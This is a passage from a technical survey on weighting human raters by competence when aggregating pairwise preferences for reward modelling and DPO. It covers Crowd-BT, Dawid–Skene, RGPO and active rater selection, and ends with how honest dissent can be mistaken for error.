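| Plain Bradley–Terry | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| Heterogeneous Thurstone | 79.17% | 69.30% |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| Heterogeneous Bradley–Terry | 79.20% | 69.53% |
| BoRaEM | 79.21% | 69.59% |

On the face-age data, BoRaEM correctly orders two more pairs per thousand than plain Bradley–Terry. The gain is small partly because the dataset's creators had already used gold questions to remove spammers. Each photograph also appears in about 55 comparisons, so ordinary mistakes largely average out.

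The gains of 1.3 to 2 points on the reading data are more useful. Crowd-BT does best there, which might mean that inattention was a bigger problem than poor judgement, but a half-point lead on one dataset is weak evidence. Jin and colleagues used a slightly different version of the same data and found the heterogeneous Bradley–Terry model slightly ahead of Crowd-BT, with a Kendall's tau of 0.376 against 0.374, compared with 0.347 for plain Bradley–Terry.

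BoRaEM and the heterogeneous Bradley–Terry method use the same model of the rater and, as expected, are almost equally accurate. The practical difference is speed. On the face-age data, BoRaEM took 7 seconds, the heterogeneous Bradley–Terry method took 83 and Crowd-BT took 138.

Jin and colleagues also asked 199 online workers to compare the populations of 15 countries, with 16 pairs per worker. Kendall's tau rose from 0.752 with plain Bradley–Terry to 0.790 with their model. Their model therefore put only two more of the 105 pairs of countries in the right order, 94 instead of 92.

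Competence estimates matter far more when some raters are actively misleading. These are results from Jin and colleagues' simulation, given as Kendall's tau with the true ranking. The raters either all have a competence of 2.5, or three have a competence of 5 and six have a competence of 1:

| Raters | Comparisons per rater | Plain Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT | Heterogeneous Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
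| Equal | 76 | 0.820 | 0.803 | 0.807 |
| Unequal | 76 | 0.768 | 0.813 | 0.819 |
| Unequal | 304 | 0.896 | 0.930 | 0.930 |
| Unequal, a third reversed | 76 | 0.407 | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| Unequal, a third reversed | 304 | 0.663 | 0.931 | 0.932 |

With plenty of data, reversed answers do not harm the models that estimate competence, because these models flip them back. Plain Bradley–Terry has no way to correct them. Shejole and colleagues saw the same pattern when they added artificial spammers to the face-age data until these made up 44 per cent of all raters. They tested spammers who clicked at random, always chose the same side, or reversed the truth, as well as a mixture. BoRaEM and the two heterogeneous models held up best, while the performance of plain Bradley–Terry fell substantially.

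When raters are equally good, as in the top row of the table, the extra parameters only fit noise and make the ranking slightly worse. Estimating competence does more harm when each rater gives very few answers. In another simulation, Shejole and colleagues had 500 raters of varying competence, none of them adversarial, compare 100 items. With only a few answers per rater, plain Bradley–Terry did better than all the models that estimated competence. With more data, those models did better.

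Sparse data also make the results depend on regularisation. Chen and colleagues add a virtual item that a perfect virtual rater judges to win once and lose once against every real item. This keeps the scores finite and links items that nobody compared. In Jin and colleagues' tests on the reading data, changing the weight of these virtual comparisons moved Crowd-BT's tau between 0.349 and 0.374, a range about as large as the gain from modelling competence. Jin and colleagues' headline figures use the best setting for each method, which they could find only because they had the true answers. They point out that a developer without any gold comparisons has no data for tuning the setting.

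The questions in all the real datasets here also have factual answers. A rater who thinks a 30-year-old looks older than a 50-year-old is wrong, so the model should give this rater less weight. The tests can't show what happens when raters judge poems, where someone who disagrees with the rest may only have different taste.

### Biases with a pattern

A single competence score measures how often a rater goes wrong but not in which direction. Someone who always clicks the left-hand response agrees with the true order about half the time if positions are random, so Crowd-BT treats this person as a random spammer. That is fine for a pure spammer, but it wastes information from a rater who clicks left only when tired or unsure, because that rater's choices of the response on the right are probably sincere.

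Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, model this directly. Their method, FactorBT, assumes that a rater gives a sincere Bradley–Terry answer with probability $q$ and otherwise reacts to features that should not matter:

$$P(A \succ B) = q\,\sigma(\Delta) + (1-q)\,\sigma(r \cdot x)$$

Here $x$ describes the features, such as which response was on the left, and $r$ is the rater's sensitivity to them. Suppose A is ahead by 2 points, and the rater is sincere 80 per cent of the time and clicks left nine times in ten otherwise. The rater chooses A 88 per cent of the time when it is on the left and 72 per cent when it is on the right.

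The researchers tested the method on the reading data by adding up to one artificial left-clicker for every real rater. Only FactorBT's accuracy stayed stable. The other methods may have lost so much accuracy because the left-clickers voted on a fixed list of 1,424 tasks. If each task always shows the same passage on the left, every left-clicker votes for that passage and the errors add up. Randomising the order for each rater would turn most of this bias into chance error, which is much easier to average out, and would take less work than developing a new statistical model.

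In a second test, raters compared the first page of Google's results with the fifth page of Yandex's, so Google should have won easily. But the raters came from Yandex's crowdsourcing platform, and some apparently recognised and favoured Yandex's design. FactorBT and plain Bradley–Terry kept Google ahead however many left-clickers the team added, but Crowd-BT did not.

The third test compared Yandex's first page with Google's results for a deliberately spoiled query, such as "Tom" in place of "Tom and Jerry". Half the artificial spammers always clicked left and half always chose Yandex. This time Crowd-BT looked steadier than FactorBT, a result that Bugakova and colleagues say needs further study. But Yandex was the right answer in this test, so the spammers who always chose it were always correct. A method that gave their answers high weight would score well even if it did not model their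 bias.

An earlier paper, *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (2016), models each rater as having a fixed bias towards one side of the screen. It then identifies the biased raters with a test that limits the share of flagged raters who are actually unbiased. Bugakova and colleagues object that discarding all of these raters' answers also discards their unbiased ones.

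BARP, another method that Shejole and colleagues tested, deals with raters who favour a group of items. It adds a rater's bias, $\theta$, to the perceived score of every item in the group:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\Delta + \theta(g_A - g_B)\big)$$

where $g$ is 1 for items in the group and 0 for the rest. If a rater has a bias of 0.5 towards seeing men as older, and a man and a woman look equally old, the rater picks the man 62 per cent of the time. The bias cancels when both people are men or both are women. BARP made little difference in Shejole and colleagues' tests, with accuracies of 79.08 per cent on face age and 68.19 per cent on reading difficulty, and it gave little protection against added spammers, since they had no bias for or against a group.

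BARP can recover only the differences between raters' biases. If every rater sees men as older by the same amount, the model fits the data equally well with every man's score raised and all the biases set to zero. Position bias is easier to correct because the same item can appear on the left for one rater and on the right for another, whereas an item's group never changes. In reward modelling, the same limit applies when all raters share a bias towards confident answers.

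### What gold questions add

Gold questions supply some of the outside information that joint estimation lacks. They show which end of the ranking is better, can reveal a bias that all the raters share, and provide a standard for choosing settings such as the amount of regularisation.

Chen and colleagues recommend gold questions for Crowd-BT only when spammers and saboteurs are so common that the average rater is no better than random. In that case they set each rater's starting η to the share of gold questions the rater got right. Shejole and colleagues overstate this when they say that Crowd-BT needs gold questions to get started.

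A short test gives only a rough measure of competence. Suppose a developer asks ten gold questions and keeps raters who get at least eight right. Someone who clicks at random passes about 5 per cent of the time, so the test catches most spammers. But a rater who is right 80 per cent of the time fails it nearly a third of the time. Joint estimation can use all of a rater's answers instead of ten, and it can reduce a mediocre rater's weight without removing the rater.

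The difficulty of the gold questions also matters. The face-age screening used pairs with age gaps so large that nobody could dispute the answer. In the β model, raters with competences of 0.5 and 1 both get over 98 per cent of such questions right if the gap is 8. Easy gold questions can therefore identify people who aren't paying attention, but they are little help in identifying who can judge a close pair. Harder questions would be more informative, but the developer would need an expert to decide the correct answers, and some pairs, such as two good poems, may not have one.

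Chen and colleagues suggest that a developer without experts can make gold questions from the data, by taking pairs that more than ten raters have judged with at least 90 per cent agreement. This costs nothing extra, but the questions will mostly be easy, and their answers will include any mistake that most raters share. They also propose choosing both the next pair and the next rater as the data come in. The system sometimes tests a rater with a pair whose order is already clear, and sometimes gives out an uncertain pair to improve the scores. They report reaching 90 per cent of the best accuracy for 3 per cent of the full labelling cost.

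### Raters who never judge the same responses

All of these methods require raters' judgements to overlap. Two raters' pairs must share items or connect through other raters' comparisons, but the raters don't have to judge the same pair. Each photograph and reading passage appears in about 50 comparisons, so they meet this condition.

Ordinary preference data usually lack the overlap between raters needed to estimate each rater's competence. InstructGPT's contractors ranked responses to roughly 800 prompts each, which is plenty for judging a person, but they seldom saw the same prompts. If every response gets its own score, the scores can match each contractor's rankings perfectly, so no contractor appears to make mistakes.

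One solution is to compute the scores from features shared by responses to different prompts, as a reward model does. *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2018) combines a simple scoring function of this kind with a flip probability for each rater, which is 1 minus Crowd-BT's η. The algorithm alternates between estimating the true order of each pair and updating the scoring function and the flip probabilities.

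Suppose the scoring function scores A and B equally. A rater with a flip probability of 0.1 prefers A, while raters with flip probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4 prefer B. The odds that A is better are (0.9/0.1) × (0.3/0.7) × (0.4/0.6), or 2.6 to 1, which is a 72 per cent chance. The algorithm then updates each rater's flip probability to the expected share of that rater's answers that are wrong, given these estimates. When only one rater has judged a pair, the scoring function is the only check on that rater's answer.

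The sign problem remains, because reversing the scoring function and replacing every flip probability $f$ with $1-f$ fits the data equally well. Gupta and Narayanan start from random values, so chance determines the direction unless most of the starting flip probabilities are below one half. They also describe a version in which the flip probability depends on the pair, so the same person can be reliable on code and unreliable on poems. This is more realistic than using one number per rater, but it makes it harder to tell whether the rater or the scoring function is wrong about a type of response.

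## Weighting raters when training a language model

Most responses in language-model datasets appear in only one pair, which is far too little data to fit a score to each response. But DPO only needs to know which response in each pair is better, so a developer can treat each pair as a separate question with an unknown correct answer, then estimate the answers and the raters' error rates together.

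### A table of errors for each rater

The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method in 1979, for medical records in which several clinicians assess the same patient. It gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater gives each answer for each true answer. Here are two invented raters, one careful and one who avoids taking sides:

| True answer | Careful rater answers A / tie / B | Hedging rater answers A / tie / B |
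|---|---|---|
| A better | 80% / 10% / 10% | 25% / 70% / 5% |
| Tie | 20% / 60% / 20% | 10% / 80% / 10% |
| B better | 10% / 10% / 80% | 5% / 70% / 25% |

A single competence number would only mark the hedging rater as poor. The table also shows that when one response is better and this rater states a preference, they choose the better response five times in six.

The method alternates between two updates. The first takes the tables as given and works out how probable each true answer is. For pair $i$, the probability $\gamma_{it}$ that the true answer is $t$ is

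$$\gamma_{it} \propto \pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}$$

where $\pi_t$ is the share of all pairs whose true answer is $t$, $y_{ij}$ is rater $j$'s answer and $C^{(j)}$ is that rater's table. The second update takes these probabilities as given and re-estimates the tables:

$$C^{(j)}_{tk} = \frac{\sum_i \gamma_{it}\,[y_{ij}=k]}{\sum_i \gamma_{it}}$$

The sums run over the pairs that rater $j$ judged, and the bracket is 1 if the rater answered $k$ and 0 otherwise. The new $\pi_t$ is the average of $\gamma_{it}$ over all pairs.

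Suppose three careful raters judge a pair and answer A, A and B, while two hedging raters call it a tie. A plain count gives A and a tie two votes each. If A and B are each better in 40 per cent of all pairs and neither is better in 20 per cent, the first update gives A a probability of 83 per cent, B 10 per cent and a tie 7 per cent. The tie votes count for little because the hedging raters would probably have cast them anyway. If careful raters had cast them, a tie would have a probability of 67 per cent.

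The second update then adds 0.83 of a pair to the dissenting careful rater's record of answering B when A was better, and 0.10 of a pair to the record of answering B correctly. If this keeps happening, the rater's table shows a higher error rate and their votes count for less in the next round.

Like Crowd-BT and the β models, the method can converge to a local rather than global maximum of the likelihood, and it needs most raters to be better than chance. It also assumes that raters make mistakes independently given the true answer, so it counts the judgements of two raters who both favour long answers as independent evidence. Because each rater's table is the same for every pair, a rater given harder pairs will look less competent than one given easier pairs.

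### Data that identify the raters

These weighting methods require more than one vote per pair, so that votes can be checked against each other. The developer also needs to know who cast each vote, and few public datasets include both multiple votes per pair and rater identities.

MultiPref has 10,461 pairs with four votes each, and it identifies all 227 raters, some of whom are domain experts. PRISM also identifies its participants, but they wrote their own prompts and rated the answers they received, so no two of them judged the same response. Its data can be used to study how people differ, but not to identify who is mistaken on a given pair. HelpSteer2 has several judgements of each pair but no rater identities, and Anthropic's widely used comparisons of helpful and harmless answers have neither.

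### From votes to a weighted loss

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied Dawid and Skene's method to DPO. Their procedure, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), has five steps:

1. Reduce each rater's answer to A, tie or B, and run the alternating updates until they settle.
2. Give each rater a reliability score, the average of the three diagonal entries in their table. The careful rater above gets 0.73 and the hedging rater 0.43. Random guessing would get 0.33.
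3. Take the most probable true answer for each pair, and drop the pair if that answer is a tie.
4. Leave out the tie votes, and work out how strongly the remaining raters agree, counting each vote in proportion to the rater's reliability.
5. Turn this agreement into a weight and multiply the pair's DPO loss by it.

The fourth step uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the votes divide. If $P$ is the share of reliability on one side, the agreement $s$ and the weight $w$ are

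$$s = 1 + P\log_2 P + (1-P)\log_2(1-P), \qquad w = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh\frac{s}{\lambda} + 1\right)$$

The agreement runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous vote. The scaling coefficient $\lambda$ controls how steeply the weight rises with it, and the team normally set it to 1. With equally reliable raters, the weights are as follows:

| Vote | Agreement $s$ | Weight, λ = 1 | Weight, λ = 3 |
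|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| 4–1 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| 3–2 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Even split | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

RGPO's weights cannot fall below a half because $s$ is never negative, so contested pairs get more than the minimal weight Huang and colleagues describe. With λ at 1, a 3–2 vote counts 58 per cent as much as a unanimous one.

An even split among raters can still produce a training pair. In one of the paper's examples, two MultiPref raters preferred one list of ways to keep food warm and two preferred the other. A simple count would have given a tie, but RGPO picked a winner and trained on the pair with a weight of at least 0.5.

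The reliability scores also have little effect on the weights. Suppose three raters outvote one. If all four are equally reliable, the pair gets a weight of 0.59. If the three have scores of 0.5 and the dissenter has 0.8, the weight falls only to 0.53. A rater who guesses at random still gets a third of the influence of a perfect one in this step, although the alternating updates would correctly give those guesses no weight. Reliability therefore matters mainly earlier in RGPO, when it infers the true answers.

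### Results

Huang and colleagues trained two small models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with and without RGPO. They tried it with DPO and with two variants. SimPO drops the reference model and scores a response by its average log-probability per token, while IPO aims for a fixed gap between the two responses instead of an ever larger one. Without RGPO, the team gave every rater an equal vote and dropped ties. These are the win rates before and after adding RGPO, with AlpacaEval corrected for length:

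| Data and method | Llama, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 30.28% | 36.9% | 49.12% | 74.4% |
| MultiPref, DPO | 35.55 → 38.30% | 43.7 → 46.6% | 50.82 → 51.95% | 78.2 → 77.1% |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 60.45 → 63.29% | 36.1 → 37.6% | 73.09 → 80.05% | 82.8 → 85.2% |
| MultiPref, IPO | 42.04 → 42.94% | 51.9 → 53.1% | 54.56 → 55.82% | 81.3 → 80.9% |
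| HelpSteer2, DPO | 28.78 → 31.82% | 35.0 → 36.7% | 44.34 → 46.42% | 74.8 → 76.9% |
| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 28.62 → 40.32% | 6.1 → 26.1% | 31.01 → 38.46% | 56.7 → 64.9% |
| HelpSteer2, IPO | 38.72 → 38.78% | 40.0 → 41.8% | 47.56 → 48.19% | 76.4 → 78.5% |

RGPO raised 22 of these 24 win rates, typically by 1 to 3 points. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, so the rise from 43.7 to 46.6 per cent amounts to about 15 more wins, and the fall from 78.2 to 77.1 per cent amounts to about five fewer.

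RGPO's largest gains came in training runs that had gone badly wrong. SimPO on HelpSteer2 cut Llama's Arena-Hard win rate from 36.9 to 6.1 per cent. Adding RGPO raised it to 26.1, still worse than with no preference training. For Qwen on AlpacaEval, none of the six HelpSteer2 runs matched the model before preference training. RGPO may well make a fragile method less likely to fail, but a developer with these results would do better to choose a different method or dataset.

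The team ran each setting with one random seed, so their significance tests don't measure how much the results would vary if they trained the same model again. Their tests of λ suggest that the results would vary a lot. Raising λ from 2.5 to 3 barely changes the weights, with a unanimous pair going from 0.69 to 0.66 and an even split staying at 0.50. Yet Llama's AlpacaEval win rate with DPO on MultiPref rose from 36.40 to 39.08 per cent, about as much as the whole gain from RGPO at λ = 1.

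The mean gain over plain DPO across the six values of λ tested is 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 1.6 on Arena-Hard. This average is a steadier estimate than the result for any single value, and all six values beat plain DPO on both benchmarks. That looks like a small real improvement, although it still depends on a single run of the baseline.

### What produces the gain

RGPO changes three things at once: which response wins, which pairs stay in the data, and how much each remaining pair counts. Huang and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn, using Llama, DPO and MultiPref:

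| Version | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 35.55% | 43.7% |
| Agreement weights only | 35.77% | 42.5% |
| Inferred answers only | 37.48% | 45.4% |
| Full RGPO | 38.30% | 46.6% |
| DPO with low-confidence votes removed | 36.08% | 45.2% |

The weights alone didn't help, and most of the gain came from the inferred answers. Huang and colleagues also tried using the agreement $s$ itself as the weight, so that a 3–2 vote counted only 3 per cent as much as a 5–0 vote, but the AlpacaEval win rate was 35.54 per cent, the same as for plain DPO. They suggest that the weights were too small overall and weakened the training. If so, the test is weak evidence on whether contested pairs should have less influence.

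The inferred answers may have helped mainly by removing pairs from the training data. Equal voting resulted in ties for 12 per cent of MultiPref pairs, and RGPO for 29 per cent. Tied pairs were dropped, so the baseline trained on 9,177 pairs and RGPO on 7,424, or 19 per cent fewer. On HelpSteer2 the share of ties rose from 12 to 32 per cent. The paper reports that RGPO cut training time by about 19 per cent and attributes this to cleaner data, but the 19 per cent reduction in pairs is enough to explain it.

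Dropping those pairs could help even without any estimate of competence. If four raters split 2–1 with one tie, the two responses are probably about equally good, whoever the raters are. A developer could instead drop every pair without a clear majority. A proper test would compare RGPO with that rule when both drop the same number of pairs, but the paper doesn't include one.

Huang and colleagues compare RGPO with a filter that removes votes MultiPref's raters had marked as "not confident" or a "random guess". The filter did worse than RGPO, so they conclude that RGPO's gain isn't simply due to removing doubtful data. But the filter removed only 1,712 of 41,844 votes, about 4 per cent, whereas RGPO removed 19 per cent of the pairs. Even so, the filter achieved about half of RGPO's gain on Arena-Hard.

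The gains on HelpSteer2 are evidence for filtering and weighting contested pairs, but hardly for estimating the competence of individual raters, because the dataset doesn't identify them. The team used the position of each answer in the list as a stand-in, treating everyone who gave the first answer to some pair as one person. The six positions had reliability scores between 0.48 and 0.70 and different patterns of marking, which the team took as evidence that the positions carry useful information. These differences could have other causes. For instance, if the later positions exist only for pairs on which the first raters disagreed, they will look less reliable because those pairs are harder.

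Even on MultiPref, some scores are doubtful. Raters averaged 0.65, and most scored between 0.5 and 0.8. Huang and colleagues traced most scores below 0.4 to raters who had judged very few pairs. Each table has six free numbers, so ten or twenty votes are too few to estimate it. An obvious improvement would be to pull uncertain estimates towards the group's average, as *PEBS* does for ratings.

The evaluation also used judge models instead of people, so the results show that RGPO somewhat improved the policies as judged by those models. MultiPref's human raters might not have noticed a difference. The team trained small sets of added weights instead of the whole network. Larger models might average out mistakes better, which would leave less for RGPO to correct.

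### Learning competence inside the network

RGPO estimates each rater's competence before training starts, using only the votes and not the text. A network can instead learn each rater's competence while it learns the task, much as in Gupta and Narayanan's method, so in principle one vote per example is enough.

*REALM* (2026) adds one number per rater to the fine-tuning of a language model and learns it without gold labels. In tests on five datasets with three groups of raters whose true expertise was known, it ranked the raters correctly every time. On the four datasets with more than two possible answers, its estimates ranged from 0.81 to 0.99 for raters with a true expertise of 0.9, and from 0.00 to 0.26 for raters with a true expertise of 0.1.

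It did badly on PIQA, a set of two-choice questions about everyday physical tasks, where the estimate for the reliable rater fell to 0.28. Good and bad raters are harder to tell apart when there are only two options, because a random guesser is right half the time, compared with a fifth of the time when there are five. Preference comparisons also usually have two options, and often have no correct answer, which makes them a harder case than most of these datasets.

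### Expertise that varies by topic

A rater who judges tax advice well may judge code poorly, but *REALM* and RGPO both give each rater one overall number. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (2021) describes earlier methods for crowdsourced labels that discover topics in the data, such as sport or politics, and estimate each rater's expertise on each topic.

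Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, do the same for preference data. They extend the β model by giving rater $j$ a separate competence $\beta_j^{(k)}$ for each topic $k$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta_j^{(k)}\Delta\big)$$

This is more realistic but needs much more data. If MultiPref's prompts fell into ten equally common topics, the model would have to estimate 2,270 competences, with about 18 votes for each. Their later survey describes an option that needs less data. It predicts competence from facts about the rater, such as their background, so each rater's votes also help estimate the competence of similar raters.

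Choosing the right rater for each comparison could help a lot if expertise is specialised. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, simulated four raters who each judged one region of a task well and were close to guessing elsewhere. They used these raters' comparisons to train two simulated robots, one to balance a pole on a cart and one to walk. Average rewards over five runs were 396 for balancing and 259 for walking when each comparison went to a random rater, and rose to 756 and 890 when it went to the best rater for that comparison.

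The walking result is clear, but the pole result is less so because its standard deviation was over 330 in both cases. The simulation also gave the algorithm each rater's true expertise, which no developer knows. It had only four raters, whose skills barely overlap, so a rater chosen at random is usually a bad choice. The difference would be much smaller with a group of generalists.

Some comparisons had no good judge, because the two clips came from different raters' regions. The researchers tried to avoid these by choosing pairs of similar clips. This raised the walking reward to 950 but lowered the pole reward to 580, perhaps because comparing similar clips often gives the network little information. When they also favoured pairs on which several reward networks' predictions differed, the rewards were 939 for walking and 794 for the pole. Comparisons across prompts would create the same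 difficulty for language models, since few people can judge both a legal answer and a piece of code.

Raters can also be incompetent in different ways on the same topic. *Leveraging Demonstrations to Improve Online Learning* (Hao, Jain and colleagues, 2023) divides an expert's competence into knowledgeability, which is how accurately they judge the value of each option, and deliberateness, which is how consistently they choose the option they believe is better. Suppose A is 1 point better than B, and the error in an expert's belief about each option has a standard deviation of 1. About 24 per cent of such experts will believe that B is better. The most deliberate of them will choose B every time, so asking them again won't reveal the error. Asking again helps when someone knows the right answer but chooses carelessly.

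Their experiments concern a simple learning problem with demonstrations, not language models or comparisons. An algorithm that accounted for the expert's competence learned much more from the demonstrations than one that treated the expert's choices as random. The distinction still matters for preference data because a single β can't separate limited competence from randomness. A developer would respond to them differently, giving better training to a rater who lacks competence and repeating questions to one who answers inconsistently.

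### Choosing whom to ask

A developer who can estimate raters' competence before collecting all the data can use those estimates to assign the remaining comparisons. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) found that a less accurate rater can be more informative than the best one available, because a perfect rater's choices reveal only which response is better. Occasional mistakes on close pairs also reveal how close the responses are.

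Under the β model, the information that one answer gives about a gap $\Delta$ is

$$I = \beta^2\, p\,(1-p), \qquad p = \sigma(\beta\Delta)$$

If the gap is 1, a rater with β = 1 provides 0.20 units of information per answer, one with β = 2.4 provides 0.44, and one with β = 8 provides only 0.02. The last rater picks the better response 99.97 per cent of the time, so another correct answer adds almost no information about the size of the gap. For any gap, the most informative rater is one who gets that pair right about 92 per cent of the time.

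Barnett and colleagues tested this with 21 simulated raters, whose β ranged from 0 to 4, comparing restaurants on cleanliness, spiciness and vegan options. For each question, the algorithm chose the rater whose answer was expected to improve its estimates most. Over 100 questions, it learned the true preferences more accurately than always asking the most accurate rater, asking raters at random, or always asking one with β = 1. It asked the most accurate raters first, to learn which features people liked, then less accurate ones, to learn how much they liked them.

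This result depends heavily on the β model being right. If a rater's mistakes are wrong clicks, as in Crowd-BT, they are just as common on easy pairs as on hard ones and carry no information about the gap. The algorithm was also given every rater's β in advance. A developer who only wants a reward model to rank responses correctly, for best-of-N sampling, has little use for the exact gaps and is generally better off with the sharper rater.

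Liu and colleagues choose the response pair and the rater together. For every available combination, they calculate how much an answer would reduce the overall uncertainty in the reward model. The best combinations match an informative rater with two responses whose difference in reward is still uncertain. Liu and colleagues prove that, with enough data, this method gives more precise reward estimates than choosing only the pairs or only the raters. They also report better reward estimates and best-of-N choices in tests on several language-model datasets, including PRISM, where they estimated raters' competences from past answers. The theory assumes that these competences are known and that only the last layer of the reward model changes.

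*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) considers whether to ask a rater at all, as well as which one to ask. In its main example, a system recommends conferences to a student. Each day it either makes a recommendation or asks one of three professors which of two types of paper is more relevant. Asking uses up a day, so the system should ask only when the answer might change its recommendations.

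Their planning algorithm earned more than simpler schedules, which asked one professor questions for 50, 100 or 200 days and then stopped. It also did much better when it could choose the professor than when it got one at random. But the comparison with the simpler schedules is tilted in its favour, because they always used the middle professor, whose β was 0.01. With the relevance scores in the paper's example, that professor picks the more relevant type of paper at most 52 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50.

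The researchers also applied the method to simulated vaccine trials, with medical tests of varying price and accuracy in place of raters. Their algorithm was the only one that both identified the most effective vaccine and reduced infections during the trial. A strategy that vaccinated patients without ever testing them earned slightly more on average because it avoided the cost of testing, but it never identified the best vaccine.

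Freedman and colleagues assume that all raters want the same thing and differ only in how well they judge it. Barnett and colleagues make the same assumption, but note that people may disagree about restaurants because their tastes differ. In that case, an algorithm that seeks out the most "rational" raters would favour people whose tastes match its current estimate of what raters want.

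## When inconsistency is not incompetence

Methods that weight raters by competence assume that each comparison has one true answer and count any other answer as an error. When the task is judging poems, raters with minority tastes can therefore get low competence scores.

Suppose ten raters each compare the same 20 pairs of poems. In ten pairs one poem is plainly better written, and everyone picks it. The other ten pairs set a sentimental poem against a plain one of equal skill. Seven raters always choose the sentimental poem and three always choose the plain one. Nobody ever slips or changes their mind. The simplest joint estimate gives each rater a single probability of answering correctly, and it works like this:

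1. Start every rater at 80 per cent. Each vote then multiplies the odds by 4, so a 7–3 vote makes it 256 to 1 that the sentimental poem is truly better.
2. Check each rater against these inferred answers. The seven match on all 20 pairs and get a competence of almost 100 per cent. The three match only on the ten clear pairs and get 50 per cent.
3. Infer the answers again. A rater at 50 per cent might as well be flipping a coin, so the three raters' votes now count for nothing, and further rounds leave them there.

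Plain Bradley–Terry would put the sentimental poem 0.85 ahead. Once the method gives the three dissenting votes no weight, the remaining votes are unanimous, and the gap grows as large as the regularisation allows. The three raters' votes also have no weight on new pairs, so if they and one of the seven judge another sentimental poem against a plain one, the one outvotes the three. If 15 of the 20 pairs had been divisive, the three would have scored 25 per cent, and the method would have reversed their votes, even on pairs where all ten raters agreed.

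If the developer had recruited seven annotators who preferred plain poems and three who preferred sentimental ones, the competence scores would have swapped, because in this example they measure only who is in the majority.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) reports the same effect in a larger simulation. It used 150 simulated raters, four fifths of them in a majority group, and five labels for each of 500 items. As the share of items on which the two groups held different opinions rose, five standard methods, including majority voting and Dawid and Skene's, recovered the minority's opinion less often but remained accurate about the majority's.

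### Telling a dissenter from a careless rater

Overall agreement can't separate the three dissenters from people who click at random, because both match the majority half the time. Asking raters to judge some pairs twice can, especially if the second showing swaps the order of the responses. These are the expected rates of agreement in the poem example:

| Rater | With own answer, same order | With own answer, order swapped | With majority, clear pairs | With majority, divisive pairs | With majority, all pairs |
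|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority taste | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Minority taste | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always clicks left | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, turn this comparison into a measurement for a single pair. Let $D_{\text{others}}$ be how often two different raters disagree about it and $D_{\text{self}}$ how often one rater disagrees with their own earlier answer. Count a choice of A as 1 and a choice of B as −1, and let $m$ be a rater's average answer over many repeats. Then

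$$D_{\text{others}} - D_{\text{self}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Var}(m)$$

where the variance is across raters. In a large population split 70–30 by taste, two random people disagree 42 per cent of the time and never disagree with themselves, so the whole 42 points is stable disagreement. If instead everyone picks the sentimental poem with a fresh 70 per cent chance each time, they disagree with themselves just as often as with others, and the difference is zero.

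A dataset with one anonymous vote per pair shows 70 per cent in both cases, and Saravanan and colleagues prove that no analysis of such votes can distinguish the two. The votes also can't reveal raters who had no preference and picked a side because the form required one, but offering a tie or "can't say" option fixes that. The researchers tested their estimates only on synthetic data. Their formula also assumes that repeated answers are independent, so a rater who remembers their first answer will look more settled than they are.

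The few measurements from real raters support different conclusions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated their comparisons after three days and chose the same side in 68.0 per cent of 75 cases. If everyone has the same chance of departing from their usual choice, that chance is one in five, and two people with identical tastes would also agree only 68 per cent of the time. InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but that figure is compatible with the raters having no stable differences in preference.

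*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports a study in which people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again in reverse order, their ratings moved by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. Yet Krippendorff's alpha between raters, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.61 for similarity of form and only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. The raters apparently had settled but different ideas of what makes two texts mean the same thing. They were not stating preferences, so the result may not carry over to preference judgements.

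Checking raters for self-agreement does not catch every bad one. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets with known spammers, one of harmful language ratings (19 spammers among 123 people) and one of answers to a survey about crowdwork (40 among 207). Most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's. The spammers who stood out tended to give the same answer over and over, which would make them look perfectly consistent on repeated questions.

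Fleisig and colleagues then ranked raters by estimated competence or by agreement with others and removed those at the bottom. The filters often removed honest dissenters. On the harmful-language data, filtering worked best when it removed only 2 to 4 per cent of raters. On the survey, no filter classified raters more accurately than assuming that nobody was a spammer, which is right for 81 per cent of them. Removing more than about 5 per cent moved the average answers away from those of the honest raters. These results support filtering lightly and relying on other evidence, such as attention checks.

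Repeating a question also can't separate lasting incompetence from a difference of values, because someone who believes something false about tax law will give the same wrong answer twice. Where gold questions can't tell the two apart, the developer has to ask people for their reasons. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses a similar check, asking raters to judge later whether their own label and explanation made sense. An answer counts as an error only if the person who gave it rejects it. This keeps dissent from being counted as error, though some people will presumably defend a bad answer because it was theirs.

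### Answers without a settled opinion

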